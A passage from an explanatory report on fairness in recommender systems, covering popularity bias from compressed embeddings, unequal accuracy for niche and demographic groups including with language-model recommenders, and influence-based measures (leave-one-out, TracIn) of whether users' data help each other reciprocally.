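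A small group can secure a place in the model by supplying enough consistent data. In tables like this one, a block's singular value is the square root of the product of its user and song counts. If users 4 and 5 both liked five songs of their own, their singular value would be √10, or about 3.16, and the model would keep their layer and drop the majority's.

Real tastes overlap more, and most people like some hits, so the leading layer largely reflects how popular each item is. In the example with five songs, the songs' numbers in the leading layer have a cosine similarity of 0.88 with their counts of likes, where 1 would mean that the two are exactly proportional. Lin and colleagues found similarities above 0.98 for three recommenders on three real datasets. When they shortened the embeddings, the leading layer gained weight relative to the others and the recommendations shifted toward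 popular items. In the extreme case, Do and colleagues cut their recommender's embeddings to one number, and it turned into a popularity list. Stopping training early also makes a model favour popular items more, because the usual methods learn the leading layer first and the others slowly.

### Two ways that compression fails artists

*When Collaborative Filtering is not Collaborative* (Liu, Baek and Eliassi-Rad, 2023) measured how compression affects individual artists. The study applied principal component analysis (PCA), which here amounts to keeping the layers, or components, with the largest singular values, to the listening records of 1,867 Last.fm users and 1,529 artists. Halving the model's error for an artist took an average of 78 components for the most popular tenth of artists and 455 for the least popular tenth. For the Brazilian singer Claudia Leitte, it took more than 1,000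 to bring the error below 20% of its starting value. Recommendations were usually best with about 32 components, because longer embeddings fitted quirks of the training data. A model of that size retains very little about most unpopular artists, although people have already supplied the data.

The second problem affects popular artists. PCA predicts user i's score for artist j as a weighted sum of that user's scores for all artists:

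x̂ᵢⱼ = Σₖ Pⱼₖ xᵢₖ

Useful recommendations depend on the weights Pⱼₖ for other artists, which let the model infer that someone who plays one singer would enjoy another. Liu and colleagues found that leading components can specialize in a single popular artist, so that Pⱼⱼ is close to 1 and the other weights are close to 0. The model then copies each listener's past plays of that artist. It reproduces existing fans' data almost perfectly but predicts near zero for anyone who has never played the artist, whatever else they like.

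Liu and colleagues analyze an idealized case where the number of users grows without limit, the audiences of popular items grow with it, and those of unpopular items stay below a fixed size. They prove that the model then predicts zero for every unpopular item and merely copies the data for every popular one. Their remedy, Item-Weighted PCA, gives less popular items more weight during training.

These results also show why an auditor shouldn't judge a model by how well it reproduces its training data. By that measure, an artist looks perfectly served if one of the model's components specializes in them.

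### Users with niche tastes

If a model retains little about unpopular items, the people who like them should get worse recommendations. Much of the evidence is from before language-model recommenders. Kowald and Lacic (2022), in *Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering-Based Multimedia Recommender Systems*, took 3,000 users from each of four sites, covering music, films, books and anime. They divided each set into three equal groups by how strongly the users leaned toward popular items, then tested four collaborative filtering methods on ratings that the models had not seen. The users who leaned least toward popular items had the largest average error in all 16 combinations of method and dataset. For matrix factorization, the errors were:

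| Dataset (rating scale) | Least popular tastes | Middle group | Most popular tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last.fm (1–1,000) | 39.6 | 32.4 | 38.6 |
| MovieLens (1–5) | 0.753 | 0.722 | 0.701 |
| BookCrossing (1–10) | 1.424 | 1.214 | 1.274 |
| MyAnimeList (1–10) | 1.010 | 0.968 | 0.951 |

The error in predicted ratings is between 3% and 12% larger for the least mainstream users than for the most mainstream. These differences are fairly small, and larger rating errors don't translate directly into worse recommendation lists. On Last.fm and BookCrossing, predictions are most accurate for the middle group, so accuracy doesn't rise steadily with mainstream taste.

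In *A Personalized Framework for Consumer and Producer Group Fairness Optimization*, Rahmani, Naghiaei and Deldjoo (2024) scored lists of ten recommendations. Mainstream users got more accurate recommendations than others, and active users got more accurate ones than inactive users. *Decoupled Recommender Systems* (2025) simulated one recommender serving everyone. Niche consumers ended up with much lower utility than mainstream ones, and the only niche provider did far worse than the other providers.

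Neophytou and colleagues found an exception. They gave each user a "pop-index", the largest p for which p% of the user's items had reached p% of the other users. On MovieLens, recommendation accuracy rose with this index. On Last.fm, accuracy was high for listeners with the most popular or most unusual tastes and lowest for those in between. Kowald and Lacic found nearly the reverse for the same site, but they used different methods, a different definition of mainstream taste, and prediction error instead of NDCG. A finding about niche users may therefore not hold for the same site under a different measure.

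### Gender and country

Neophytou and colleagues found that NDCG was higher for men than for women on both Last.fm and MovieLens, where most users are men. Users from countries with many listeners in the Last.fm data got better recommendations than those from countries with few. Sorting the countries by income per head did not produce the same pattern, which suggests that representation in the data matters more than wealth.

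Accuracy scores don't show what kind of mistakes a recommender makes. Lin, Mobasher and colleagues (2019), in *Crank up the volume*, compared the genres that people chose with those that a recommender gave them. They used ratings of 468 action films and 436 romances by 981 men and 278 women on MovieLens. Action films made up 72% of the men's choices and 50% of the women's. For each group and genre, they computed:

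bias disparity = (share of recommendations − share of choices) / share of choices

If action films made up 75% of the women's recommendations, the bias disparity would be (0.75 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.5. Both of the nearest-neighbour methods that Lin and colleagues tested gave women a larger share of action films than women had chosen. They suggest this is because men outnumber women in the data by more than three to one, so many of a woman's nearest neighbours are men.

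Two forms of matrix factorization, BiasedMF and SVD++, had the opposite effect. They recommended more romances to men and brought both groups close to an even split. Lin and colleagues call this fairer to women. But a random selection from these films would also be split almost evenly, with 52% action, and the two methods had an NDCG of only 0.20 and 0.17, compared with 0.48 for a plain list of the most popular films. They may have avoided the men's influence largely because they learned little about anyone's tastes. The results for a third form of matrix factorization, WRMF, are more encouraging. Its NDCG was 0.51, close to the 0.52 of one of the neighbour methods, and it slightly reduced the share of action films in women's recommendations.

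### People with more than one taste

An embedding can also fail someone whose individual interests are all well represented in the data. Suppose most people like either war films or musicals but not both, and the model has learned opposite embeddings for them, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0). A user embedding's dot products with these two vectors can't both be positive, so the model can't predict that anyone likes both genres. Guo, Krauth and colleagues (2021), in *The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems*, prove that a model can be unable to recommend some combinations of items to anyone, even if it can recommend each item separately.

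They tested the effect on minorities in a simulation with 20,000 users, 500 items and five topics. A fifth of the users formed a minority who liked one of four majority topics and also a minority topic that no other users liked. If recommendations had matched their true tastes, about 45% of the minority's top two items would have come from the minority topic. Matrix factorization raised this to more than 99%, and it never gave a minority user one item from each topic, though 30% of the ideal pairs were mixed. Even for an imaginary user who liked only one minority item and one majority item, the model could recommend the two together in only about 35% of cases.

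The minority in this simulation therefore got too many of the items that distinguished it from other users, whereas the minority in the table of five songs got nothing it liked. An auditor who checked only whether minority items reached minority users would have missed the problem in the simulation, because nearly all of the recommendations to those users were minority items.

Guo and colleagues gave the simulated users two separate tastes, which a single embedding handles badly, so the simulation doesn't show how common the problem is. They also examined the 400 most popular films on MovieLens, which form 79,800 pairs. Only 8% of the pairs appeared as any user's top two, although 89% of the films could appear individually. Nobody knows these users' true tastes, and some pairs may be missing because no user wants both films. Making the embeddings longer, up to 128 numbers, did not help in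 the simulations. Guo and colleagues propose giving each user several embeddings and scoring each item with the embedding that suits it best.

### Recommenders built on language models

The evidence so far suggests that using language models as recommenders reduces popularity bias but doesn't eliminate it. A language model can recommend from a description of one person's history, without compressing everybody's data into a table, which might help people with unusual tastes. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) cites research that found less popularity bias in language-model recommenders than in traditional ones, and less still with careful prompts. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) compared the models' errors on items of above-average and below-average popularity and concluded that the bias persists.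 *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (January 2026) still described the question as largely unexplored for ChatGPT. Language models may also favour items that people write about a lot, even if those items aren't popular on the platform.

There is more detailed evidence on how accuracy varies among users. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025), in *Stairway to Fairness*, tested four open models from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The models saw up to 20 items from each user's history and recommended ten new ones. Rampisela and colleagues then grouped the users by combinations of three characteristics, such as gender, age and whether they worked, and computed the Gini coefficient of NDCG twice, once for the group averages and once for individuals. For the model GLM-4-9B, the results were:

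| Dataset | Average NDCG@10 | Gini between groups | Gini between individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 0.231 | 0.130 | 0.705 |
| Last.fm | 0.462 | 0.162 | 0.462 |
| Job applications | 0.041 | 0.828 | 0.956 |

On MovieLens and Last.fm, the quality of service was fairly similar across the groups but varied widely among individuals. Rampisela and colleagues found much the same with conventional collaborative filtering. They conclude that a recommender can be fair to groups but very unfair to individuals, and recommend measuring both kinds of fairness.

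The Gini coefficients for individuals are less alarming than they look. On MovieLens, 62% of users scored zero because none of their ten recommendations was correct. Even if the others had all scored the same, the coefficient would have been 0.62. Some of those zeros are due to chance, since a user's score depends on which few films happened to be hidden. Averaging over a group cancels out much of this chance variation, so even randomly formed groups would look more equal than individuals. An auditor could check whether the same people are consistently served badly by hiding different items and seeing whose scores stay low.

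Fairness scores are hard to interpret when groups are small. The 523 job seekers fall into 36 groups with a median size of seven, and about 95% of the job seekers received no correct recommendations. A single correct recommendation can determine which group looks best served, so the coefficient of 0.828 is weak evidence about discrimination. Even the MovieLens sample is too small for some comparisons. It contains 457 men and 163 women, according to *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026), and the smallest of its 12 combined groups has two members.

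A language model may also treat people differently because of what it knows or assumes about them. Rampisela and colleagues ran each test with and without the users' characteristics in the prompt, and the scores were usually similar. One exception was Ministral-8B on Last.fm. When the prompt included gender, age and country, the model's NDCG fell from 0.310 to 0.208, and the Gini coefficient between groups rose from 0.285 to 0.358.

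*Fair on the Surface?* (2026) describes a more direct test, with users from book, film and game sites. The test gives a model the same user history twice, changing only one sentence about gender, age or race, such as "The user is a woman" to "The user is a man". It then compares the model's recommendation lists and internal representations. Because the history is the same in both prompts, the amount of data can't explain any difference between the lists. The comparison alone doesn't show which list is better, so an auditor would also need to score both against hidden items.

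### Sparse data and unpredictable tastes

A platform might object that some gaps are nobody's fault, because even the best possible recommender would serve certain users worse if it had too little data about them or their tastes were harder to predict.

Some evidence supports the first explanation. Neophytou and colleagues trained a second model to predict how well the recommender would serve each user. How much a person had used the site was the best predictor, followed by the popularity of the items they chose. Usage also differs between groups. On Last.fm, 24% of listeners aged 34 or over were in the lowest of seven usage bands, compared with 8% of those aged 19 and 20. The highest band included 16% of men and 11% of women. Differences in usage may therefore account for part of the gaps by age and gender.

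Short histories don't explain the accuracy gap that Kowald and Lacic found. On all four sites they studied, users with little interest in popular items got the least accurate predictions, even though they tended to have longer histories than other users. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) likewise found, in three benchmark datasets, more users who were both highly active and niche than chance would produce. Researchers can therefore compare active niche users with equally active mainstream ones.

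Even a user with a long history may like items that few other people have rated. The BookCrossing data contain about 3 ratings per book, and the MovieLens data 184 per film. An auditor should therefore match users on both the length of their histories and the number of people who have rated their hidden items. A stronger test is to delete ratings of popular items at random until they are as scarce as those of niche items, then retrain the model. Any gap measured after retraining is not due to the amount of data.

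To test whether some tastes are harder to predict, an auditor can keep the data fixed and change the model. If a different model narrows the gap by serving the worse-off group better, the first model missed a predictable pattern, as the rank-one model did with songs D and E. In Kowald and Lacic's MovieLens results, the least mainstream users' error was 12% larger than the most mainstream users' with a basic nearest-neighbour method and 7% larger with matrix factorization, which was also more accurate for both groups. So at least some of the larger gap was avoidable. The remaining 7% might reflect tastes that are harder to predict or a weakness that all four methods share, because this kind of experiment can't rule out a better model.

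Matching users by activity can also conceal harm. Neophytou and colleagues point out that poor recommendations may be one reason some people use a service less. If older listeners play less music because the recommendations suit them badly, comparing them only with equally inactive younger listeners removes part of the effect the auditor is trying to measure. Auditors should therefore report the gap before and after matching.

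## Measuring what each user gives to and gets from the others

Accuracy scores show how well a recommender serves Ana, but not how much of that accuracy comes from Ben's data, or how much of his comes from hers. To find out, an auditor has to trace improvements in one person's predictions to another person's ratings. Sundararajan and Krichene do this both by retraining the model without one person's data and by using TracIn, which adds up credits for these improvements while the model trains. With TracIn, they found that users of a film site got roughly as much benefit as they gave. But the balance was looser for individuals than the overall correlation suggests, and part of the balance follows from how TracIn is defined.

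### Retraining without one person's data

Leave-one-out influence compares two models, one trained on all the ratings and one trained on all except a rating z. The auditor tests both on a hidden rating z′, using the squared error or whatever other loss the model minimizes:

influence of z on z′ = loss on z′ without z − loss on z′ with z

If the loss on one of Ana's hidden ratings is 0.90 with Ben's rating in the training data and 0.95 without it, his rating has an influence of 0.05. Positive numbers mean that the data helped, and negative ones that they did harm. (In the 2022 preprint, the formula for outflow has a minus sign that the one for inflow lacks, apparently by mistake.)

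The measure is easy to explain, since it shows what would have been different if Ben had not taken part, but it takes a lot of computation. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) explain in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* that covering n ratings takes n + 1 rounds of training. Deleting one person at a time from MovieLens 100K, a set of 100,000 film ratings by 943 people, would take 944 rounds.

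Noise is a worse problem. Training starts from random embeddings, so two runs on identical data give slightly different predictions, and this difference can far exceed the effect of deleting one person. Sundararajan and Krichene divided each user's average outflow by its standard deviation over repeated measurements. A ratio below 1 means that the random variation is larger than the average outflow. With leave-one-out on MovieLens, the ratio was below 1 for more than 99% of users, with a median of 0.19, even though Sundararajan and Krichene deleted all of a user's ratings at once to make the effect larger. They therefore reported no leave-one-out results on reciprocity for MovieLens.

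If the errors are independent, the ratio grows only with the square root of the number of repetitions. Raising the median user's ratio to 2 would take about 110 repetitions, or more than 100,000 rounds of training for all 943 users. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe an approach that needs less computation. The auditor trains many models on random samples of the data, then values a rating by comparing the average loss of the models trained with it and the models trained without it. Every model therefore provides evidence about every rating. Its inventors used 4,000 models for a set of 60,000 images. Deleting a whole group's data also has a larger effect than deleting one person's, which makes it easier to measure.

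Even without noise, leave-one-out can miss what people contribute jointly. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out that deleting one of several near-copies is likely to have no effect, although the copies matter together. If Ben and a hundred people with the same tastes all gave the space opera five stars, deleting any one of them would change very little, so each of the 101 would seem to have contributed almost nothing.

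### Crediting each step of training

Pruthi and colleagues proposed TracIn as an alternative that needs only one training run. Each time the program trains on a rating z, the model's loss on a hidden rating z′ changes slightly, and TracIn credits z with the drop. If the program uses one rating at a time, the exact drops add up to the total drop in loss on z′ over training. Leave-one-out values generally don't add up this way.

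In practice, programs train on many ratings at once, and there is no obvious way to divide the resulting change among them. TracIn therefore estimates each rating's share from gradients. The gradient of a loss lists how fast it rises as each number in the model increases. Training on z moves the model's numbers in the direction opposite to z's gradient, by an amount that depends on the step size γ. The resulting drop in the loss on z′ is roughly γ times the dot product of the two gradients:

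TracIn(z, z′) = Σ γ ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(z′)

Here ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, and the sum covers every step that used z. If the two gradients point the same way, a change that reduces one loss also reduces the other.

Take a model in which each embedding is a single number. Ana, Ben, Dev and one film all have the value 1, so the predicted rating is 1 for all three people. The step size is 0.1 and the loss is half the squared error. Only changes to the film's number can affect other users, and the gradient for that number is:

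(predicted rating − actual rating) × user's number

Ana's actual rating is 3, so her gradient is −2. Ben's actual rating is 2, so his gradient is −1. Training on Ana's rating therefore helps Ben by 0.1 × (−2) × (−1) = 0.2, and training on Ben's helps Ana by the same amount.

Training on Ana's rating raises the film's number from 1 to 1.2, and Ben's loss falls from 0.50 to 0.32, a drop of 0.18. TracIn's estimate of 0.20 is close but slightly too high, because it assumes that the loss falls at its initial rate throughout the step. The error shrinks with the step size. On MovieLens, where the step size was 0.0002, Sundararajan and Krichene found that the discrepancy was at most 1.1% in four-fifths of the steps.

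Dev, whose tastes are opposed to Ana's, would rate the film 0. His gradient is +1, so Ana's rating harms him by 0.2, and his harms her equally. The table shows the credits when the program trains on all three ratings in one step:

| Rating used | Effect on Ana | Effect on Ben | Effect on Dev | Outflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's | | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Ben's | 0.2 | | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Dev's | −0.2 | −0.1 | | −0.3 |
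| Inflow | 0 | 0.1 | −0.3 | |

For longer embeddings, without the penalty on large numbers, the credit between users u and v for film i is γ · eᵤᵢ · eᵥᵢ · (pᵤ · pᵥ), where eᵤᵢ is the error in u's predicted rating. Users with similar embeddings help each other if the model underrates the film for both or overrates it for both. Swapping u and v leaves the formula unchanged.

### Inflow, outflow and the ratio between them

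With either measure of influence, a user's inflow and outflow are sums over pairs of a training rating z and a hidden rating z′:

Iᵤ = Σ influence(z, z′), with z from other users and z′ from u

Oᵤ = Σ influence(z, z′), with z from u and z′ from other users

Inflow and outflow are both net figures. Ana's outflow in the table is zero because the help she gives Ben cancels the harm she does to Dev. Total inflow always equals total outflow, since both add up the same pairs of ratings, so researchers can only learn how closely the two match for each person.

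Sundararajan and Krichene call a model α-reciprocal for a user if the ratio of the user's inflow to outflow lies between α and 1/α. A user who gets 10 and gives 20 has a ratio of 0.5, and one who gets 20 and gives 10 has a ratio of 2. Both have α = 0.5, so α measures the size of an imbalance but not its direction. If one flow is positive and the other negative, α is 0. For a whole population, they report the α that a given share of users reach.

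A program can compute the flows without handling each pair of training and hidden ratings separately. An 80:20 split of MovieLens 100K gives 80,000 training ratings and 20,000 hidden ones, or 1.6 billion pairs at every step. Because a dot product with a sum equals the sum of the dot products, the program can first add up the hidden gradients of all the other users, then multiply the total by each of Ana's training gradients. In the table, Ben's and Dev's gradients add up to −1 + 1 = 0, so Ana's outflow is 0.1 × (−2) × 0 = 0.

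Matrix factorization reduces the computation further, since each rating's gradient involves only one user embedding and one item embedding. The program has to compute 100,000 short gradients per step, of which ordinary training already needs 80,000. Sundararajan and Krichene conclude that tracking the flows adds little computation to training.

### Why the flows balance in theory

Sundararajan and Krichene prove that, under certain assumptions, each user's expected inflow equals that user's expected outflow. The theorem covers models trained by stochastic gradient descent, the method of small steps described above, and makes two assumptions about the data:

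- Training and hidden ratings are independent draws from the same distribution. Users may differ in tastes and activity, but each user's hidden ratings must resemble that user's training ratings and make up the same share of the total.
- Every step uses a fresh batch of ratings, independent of the earlier batches.

The proof looks at one step at a time. Draw one rating at random, and let gᵤ be its expected gradient if ratings by anyone other than u count as zero. Let g₋ᵤ be the expected gradient if ratings by u count as zero. For a step with B training ratings and H hidden ratings:

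expected outflow = γ · B · H · (gᵤ · g₋ᵤ)

expected inflow = γ · B · H · (g₋ᵤ · gᵤ)

The two are equal because the order of the vectors in a dot product doesn't matter. The first assumption lets the proof use the same gᵤ and g₋ᵤ for training and hidden ratings. Independence lets it replace the expected value of a product with the product of the expected values. Adding up the steps completes the proof.

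The argument does not depend on how good the model is. Expected flows balance after any number of steps, whether users help or harm each other.

The balance depends on both gradients entering the formula in the same way. Many programs clip gradients during training, which means shrinking any that exceed a limit. Some do this to keep training stable, and others to protect privacy by limiting how much one person's data can affect the model. Suppose the limit is 1. Ana's training gradient shrinks from −2 to −1, so she helps Ben by only 0.1 × (−1) × (−1) = 0.1. Ben's training gradient is already within the limit, and the program doesn't clip the gradient for Ana's hidden rating because it only measures her benefit. She therefore still gets 0.1 × (−1) × (−2) = 0.2. Ana, whose rating the model predicted less accurately than Ben's, now gets twice as much as she gives. Changes to the training method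 can shift the exchange in this way even if nobody intends them to.

### What the MovieLens experiment found

Sundararajan and Krichene trained a matrix factorization model with embeddings of 16 numbers on MovieLens 100K. They split the ratings at random ten times and trained from ten random starting points for each split. The preprint and the published version give somewhat different results:

| | 2022, one split | 2022, average of ten | 2023, one split | 2023, average of ten |
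|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of inflow and outflow | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| α that 75% of users reach | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Users with negative outflow | 16.9% | 11.1% | 19.6% | 8% |
| Users with negative inflow | 0.5% | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The correlations make the exchange look more even than it was. Users with many ratings have many in both the training data and the hidden set, so both of their flows tend to be large. This produces a high correlation even if each user's two flows match only roughly. The α scores are more informative. In the preprint's averages, a quarter of users scored below 0.48, which means that one of their flows was more than twice the other or the two had opposite signs.

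The 11.1% of people with negative outflow, about 105, are in that quarter. Their data made other people's predictions slightly worse on balance, while other people's data improved theirs. Both of their flows were small, so they hardly affect the correlation. But random error should have pushed some small inflows below zero too, and after averaging almost none were negative. The theorem doesn't explain this pattern. The cause may be that the experiment broke the assumption of fresh data, since each of its 1,000 steps used all 80,000 training ratings. Sundararajan and Krichene suggest that the assumption may still hold approximately with such large batches, because chance then has little effect on the model's path.

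Averaging over splits matters because, in any one split, at most one of two people can help the other with a given film. In this model, Ana and Ben can affect each other only through films that both have rated, and a random split puts each rating in either the training data or the hidden set. If Ana's rating of the space opera is in the training data and Ben's is hidden, she can help him with that film but he can't help her. With an 80:20 split, this happens 16% of the time, and the reverse happens equally often. In the remaining 68% of cases, neither helps the other with that film. What people give and what they get therefore balance only over many films, people and splits.

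A real user's data is split only once, into the past ratings that train the model and the future in which they receive its recommendations. The results for one split are therefore closer to what a person would experience than the averages over ten. In one split, a quarter of users scored below 0.16 or 0.20, depending on the version. This may overstate the imbalance for people who stay a long time, because the average user had only about 21 hidden ratings, and more would even out some of the chance variation.

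TracIn's outflow estimates were also very consistent, with an average more than 76 times the standard deviation for 90% of users. Sundararajan and Krichene say this ratio was computed across splits, but it more likely reflects variation between random starting points. The share of users with negative outflow was 19.6% on one split but 8% on average, so the flows must have varied considerably between splits.

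### What happens when training continues too long

On MovieLens, reciprocity was low at the start of training, rose quickly, and then declined as the model approached its final state. The decline was much larger in a second experiment, with a model that predicts the progress of diabetes in 442 patients. After 200 steps, 75% of patients had an α of at least 0.76. After 1,000 steps, 75% had an α of at least 0.20, although the loss on hidden cases had risen by only about 1%.

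Sundararajan and Krichene suggest that the cause is large individual gradients that cancel out. The example with Ana, Ben and Dev shows how this could happen. If the program keeps training on their three ratings, the film's number settles at their average, 1.67. The gradients are then −1.33 for Ana, −0.33 for Ben and 1.67 for Dev, which add up to zero, so the film's number stops changing. Yet at every further step, TracIn assigns Ana an outflow of 0.1 × (−1.33) × (−0.33 + 1.67) = −0.18, offset by an equal credit for improving her own prediction. After 1,000 such steps, her recorded harm to the other two would be about 178, although the three losses added up to only 3 at the start.

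The false credits still balance between users in this example because the same ratings are used for training and testing. With real data, the training and hidden ratings differ, so the credits may not balance, and two models that make nearly the same predictions can get very different reciprocity scores. An auditor should stop counting once the loss on hidden ratings levels off, and also report the flows at several earlier points.

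### How much of the balance comes from the measure

At each training step, TracIn gives any two ratings the same credit for their effect on each other. The theorem extends this symmetry to users by assuming that their ratings are split at random between training and testing. The MovieLens experiment met this main condition by design, because Sundararajan and Krichene split the ratings at random. The result shows that limited data and repeated visits only partly upset the balance, but it can't establish that a service whose users come and go treats them reciprocally. Splitting the ratings by date would be a more demanding test.

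A standard approximation to leave-one-out influence has the same symmetry as TracIn. The approximation, which Pruthi and colleagues give in an appendix, also multiplies the gradients of the two ratings, with a matrix between them that describes the curvature of the loss. Because this matrix is symmetric, each rating has the same estimated influence on the other. The approximation assumes that training has fully converged, which is rarely true of large neural networks, but it suggests that a model trained to minimize everyone's loss has some real tendency toward mutual influence.

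Exact leave-one-out values need not be symmetric, so they offer a more independent check. Sundararajan and Krichene used them on the diabetes data and on a set of 569 breast tumours, where each patient supplies a single case:

| α that 75% of patients reach | Leave-one-out | TracIn |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Breast cancer | 0.48 | 0.93 |

Reciprocity was much lower by the independent measure. Some of the difference is probably noise, since the median ratio of outflow to its standard deviation was only 0.30. Sundararajan and Krichene note that the two measures rank the models in the same order, but with only two models, this would happen half the time by chance.

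Equal credits also don't mean equal benefits. The 0.2 that Ana and Ben give each other is 40% of Ben's initial loss of 0.5 but only 10% of Ana's loss of 2. They may not notice any difference, because a film whose predicted rating rises from 1 to 1.2 will probably stay off both their lists. Sundararajan and Krichene acknowledge that the loss is an imperfect stand-in for what users value. Recall changes only when an item enters or leaves the list, so it has no useful gradient and the theorem doesn't apply to it. Ana's data could therefore improve Ben's top five without his data changing hers.

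### Credit for work done and the effect of leaving

TracIn measures each rating's effect when the program used it, even if later ratings would have had the same effect. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates how the final model would differ if the program had skipped one example at a particular step. It shows that an example's effect on the final model shrinks when similar examples follow it.

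In the example with single numbers, training on Ana's rating adds 0.2 to the film's number. Each later rating by someone whose number is 1 corrects a tenth of the remaining error, which also removes a tenth of what remains of Ana's effect. After 20 such ratings, only about 0.02 of her 0.2 is left. TracIn credits both Ana and the person who rated last with the full effect of their training steps, although most of Ana's effect is gone from the final model and all of the last person's remains. Wang and colleagues' formula compares a training gradient from one step with a test gradient from the end of training, so swapping the two people generally changes the result. The proof of reciprocity therefore doesn't apply to their formula.

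TracIn is better for measuring how much each person contributed to training the model, and it gives some credit to each of the 101 people who praised the space opera. To find out what others would lose if Ana left, an auditor would do better with leave-one-out, since a person can have a large outflow by TracIn and still be easy to replace.

Neither method captures effects on data that people have yet to produce. *RL-IF* (2026) compared TracIn with retraining in reinforcement learning, where a model's actions influence the data it later learns from. The two agreed well on effects one step ahead, but TracIn missed longer-run effects. Recommenders have a similar problem, since Ben's rating may change what Ana watches next, and so the data she supplies.

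Sundararajan and Krichene left open whether reciprocity would hold under the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain. It averages what a participant adds over all the groups they could join. In 2022 they considered this too much computation for most models, because valuing each group would take a separate round of training. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) avoid these extra rounds in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* by dividing the gain from each training step instead of the whole run. They prove that when this gain is estimated from gradients, as in TracIn, the Shapley value equals the TracIn score. This gives TracIn a basis in a recognized theory of fair division, but only for single steps. The Shapley version inherits the same symmetry, and it also ignores how later data would have made up for a missing rating.

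Outliers are another source of error. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) cites earlier research finding that unusual examples with very large gradients get too much credit or blame. In the breast cancer data, one patient had a very large negative inflow and outflow, and the model's loss on this patient was more than twice its loss on any other patient. An auditor who finds an extreme flow should check it by retraining without that person, which is feasible for a few people even when it isn't for everyone.

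### Outliers, late joiners and changing tastes

The theorem applies to a particular way of training, and other methods can be one-sided even with the same users. In the earlier nearest-neighbour example, Dev's ratings affect nobody else's forecasts, so his outflow and his α are both 0. In matrix factorization, he influences other users through the film embeddings, whether or not those users resemble him. Sundararajan and Krichene point out that any method would be reciprocal on average if all users had the same distribution of data, but the theorem is more interesting because it allows users to differ.

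Late joiners break the assumption that training and hidden ratings come from the same distribution. Suppose a user supplies a share a of the training ratings and makes up a share b of the later use, with the same tastes throughout. Following the steps of the proof with these shares gives:

expected outflow / expected inflow = a(1 − b) / (b(1 − a))

A newcomer who supplied 0.1% of the training ratings and accounts for 0.4% of later use has a ratio of about 0.25, and gets four times as much as they give. If these shares are reversed, the user gives four times as much as they get. The imbalance comes entirely from timing, and it may reverse or disappear as the platform retrains on newer data. People who opt out of data collection but keep using the service are the extreme case, with no outflow and usually some inflow.

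A change in tastes can upset the balance between what a person gives and gets, even if their activity stays constant. If Ana's history consists of horror films and she now watches documentaries, her data help horror fans, while her own recommendations depend on data from documentary viewers. What she gives and what she gets then depend on different people and films, so the two need not be equal.

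Sundararajan and Krichene write that real systems will "almost certainly" violate the assumption of a stable distribution, but that an auditor can measure inflow and outflow whatever the pattern of arrivals. These measures may be the more useful part of their work, since a platform can use them to find imbalances that the theorem rules out by assumption. A user's outflow differs from the contribution score of Zhang and colleagues, which combines the number of interactions with signals from training, so a finding about one may not hold for the other.

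### Exchanges between organizations

Later research on reciprocity in shared data mostly concerns organizations or networked computers rather than people using a recommender, but it shows how much the result for recommenders depends on everyone sharing one model. In *DICE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) build on Sundararajan and Krichene to study decentralized learning, in which each participant trains a separate model and exchanges updates with its neighbours in a network. They trace how one participant's data affect its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on, and define "reciprocity factors" between participants. Influence in such a network depends on a participant's position as well as its data. Equal gradients also no longer produce equal flows if the connection from A to B is stronger than the one from B to A, as it may be.

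Organizations can also require reciprocity when they exchange data. In *On the Theoretical Foundations of Data Exchange Economies*, Akrami, Garg and colleagues (2024) study how participants such as hospitals can share data without payment. A central server sets the fraction of each dataset that each participant receives, so that everyone benefits at least as much as they contribute. Sharing nothing would satisfy this rule, so they also require that no group of participants could do better by exchanging data only among themselves. They prove that an exchange meeting both conditions exists whenever extra data never make a participant worse off and benefits change smoothly with the amount shared. A recommender that pools everyone's ratings in one model can't control who benefits from whose data in this way, and the assumption that extra data never do harm fails for users like Ana and Dev, whose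 data make each other worse off.

Enforcing reciprocity can reduce the total benefit. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (2026) compares two payment schemes for participants who train a model together without sharing their data. One guarantees full reciprocity but generally doesn't produce the greatest total benefit. The other produces the greatest total benefit but guarantees full reciprocity only when the participants have the same needs and costs. Sundararajan and Krichene recommend treating reciprocity as a guardrail alongside model quality, rather than maximizing it by itself.

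## Measuring which groups' data help whom

The value of a group's data is easier to measure than the value of one person's. The effect of adding or deleting hundreds of people's data is easier to distinguish from random variation between training runs, and comparing a few groups takes only a few rounds of training. Deleting a whole group also shows what people with similar data contribute jointly, which deleting them one at a time can miss.

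Because of such joint contributions, a group's value differs from the sum of its members' values. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) corrects the sum with a term for each pair of training examples. Retraining makes such estimates unnecessary. *Differential Data Analysis for Recommender Systems* (Chow, 2013) divided the data into chunks and compared accuracy with and without each one. The chunks were sets of ratings with something in common, not sets of people. Very high and very low ratings mattered more than middling ones.

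### Adding one group at a time

Liu, Weis and colleagues, in *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations*, value groups of users. They call users with more interactions than the median "power" users and the rest "light" users. They also take the average popularity of each user's items, and call users below the median "niche" and the rest "mainstream". This gives four groups of similar size. Their procedure is:

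1. Hide 20% of every user's interactions for testing.
2. Pick a random fifth of all users as a fixed set.
3. Train one model on the fixed users' remaining interactions.
4. Train a second model on the same data plus a random sample of other users from one of the four groups.
5. Test both models on the fixed users' hidden interactions.

The group's value is the difference in recall, averaged over repeated samples:

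value = recall(fixed users + sample) − recall(fixed users alone)

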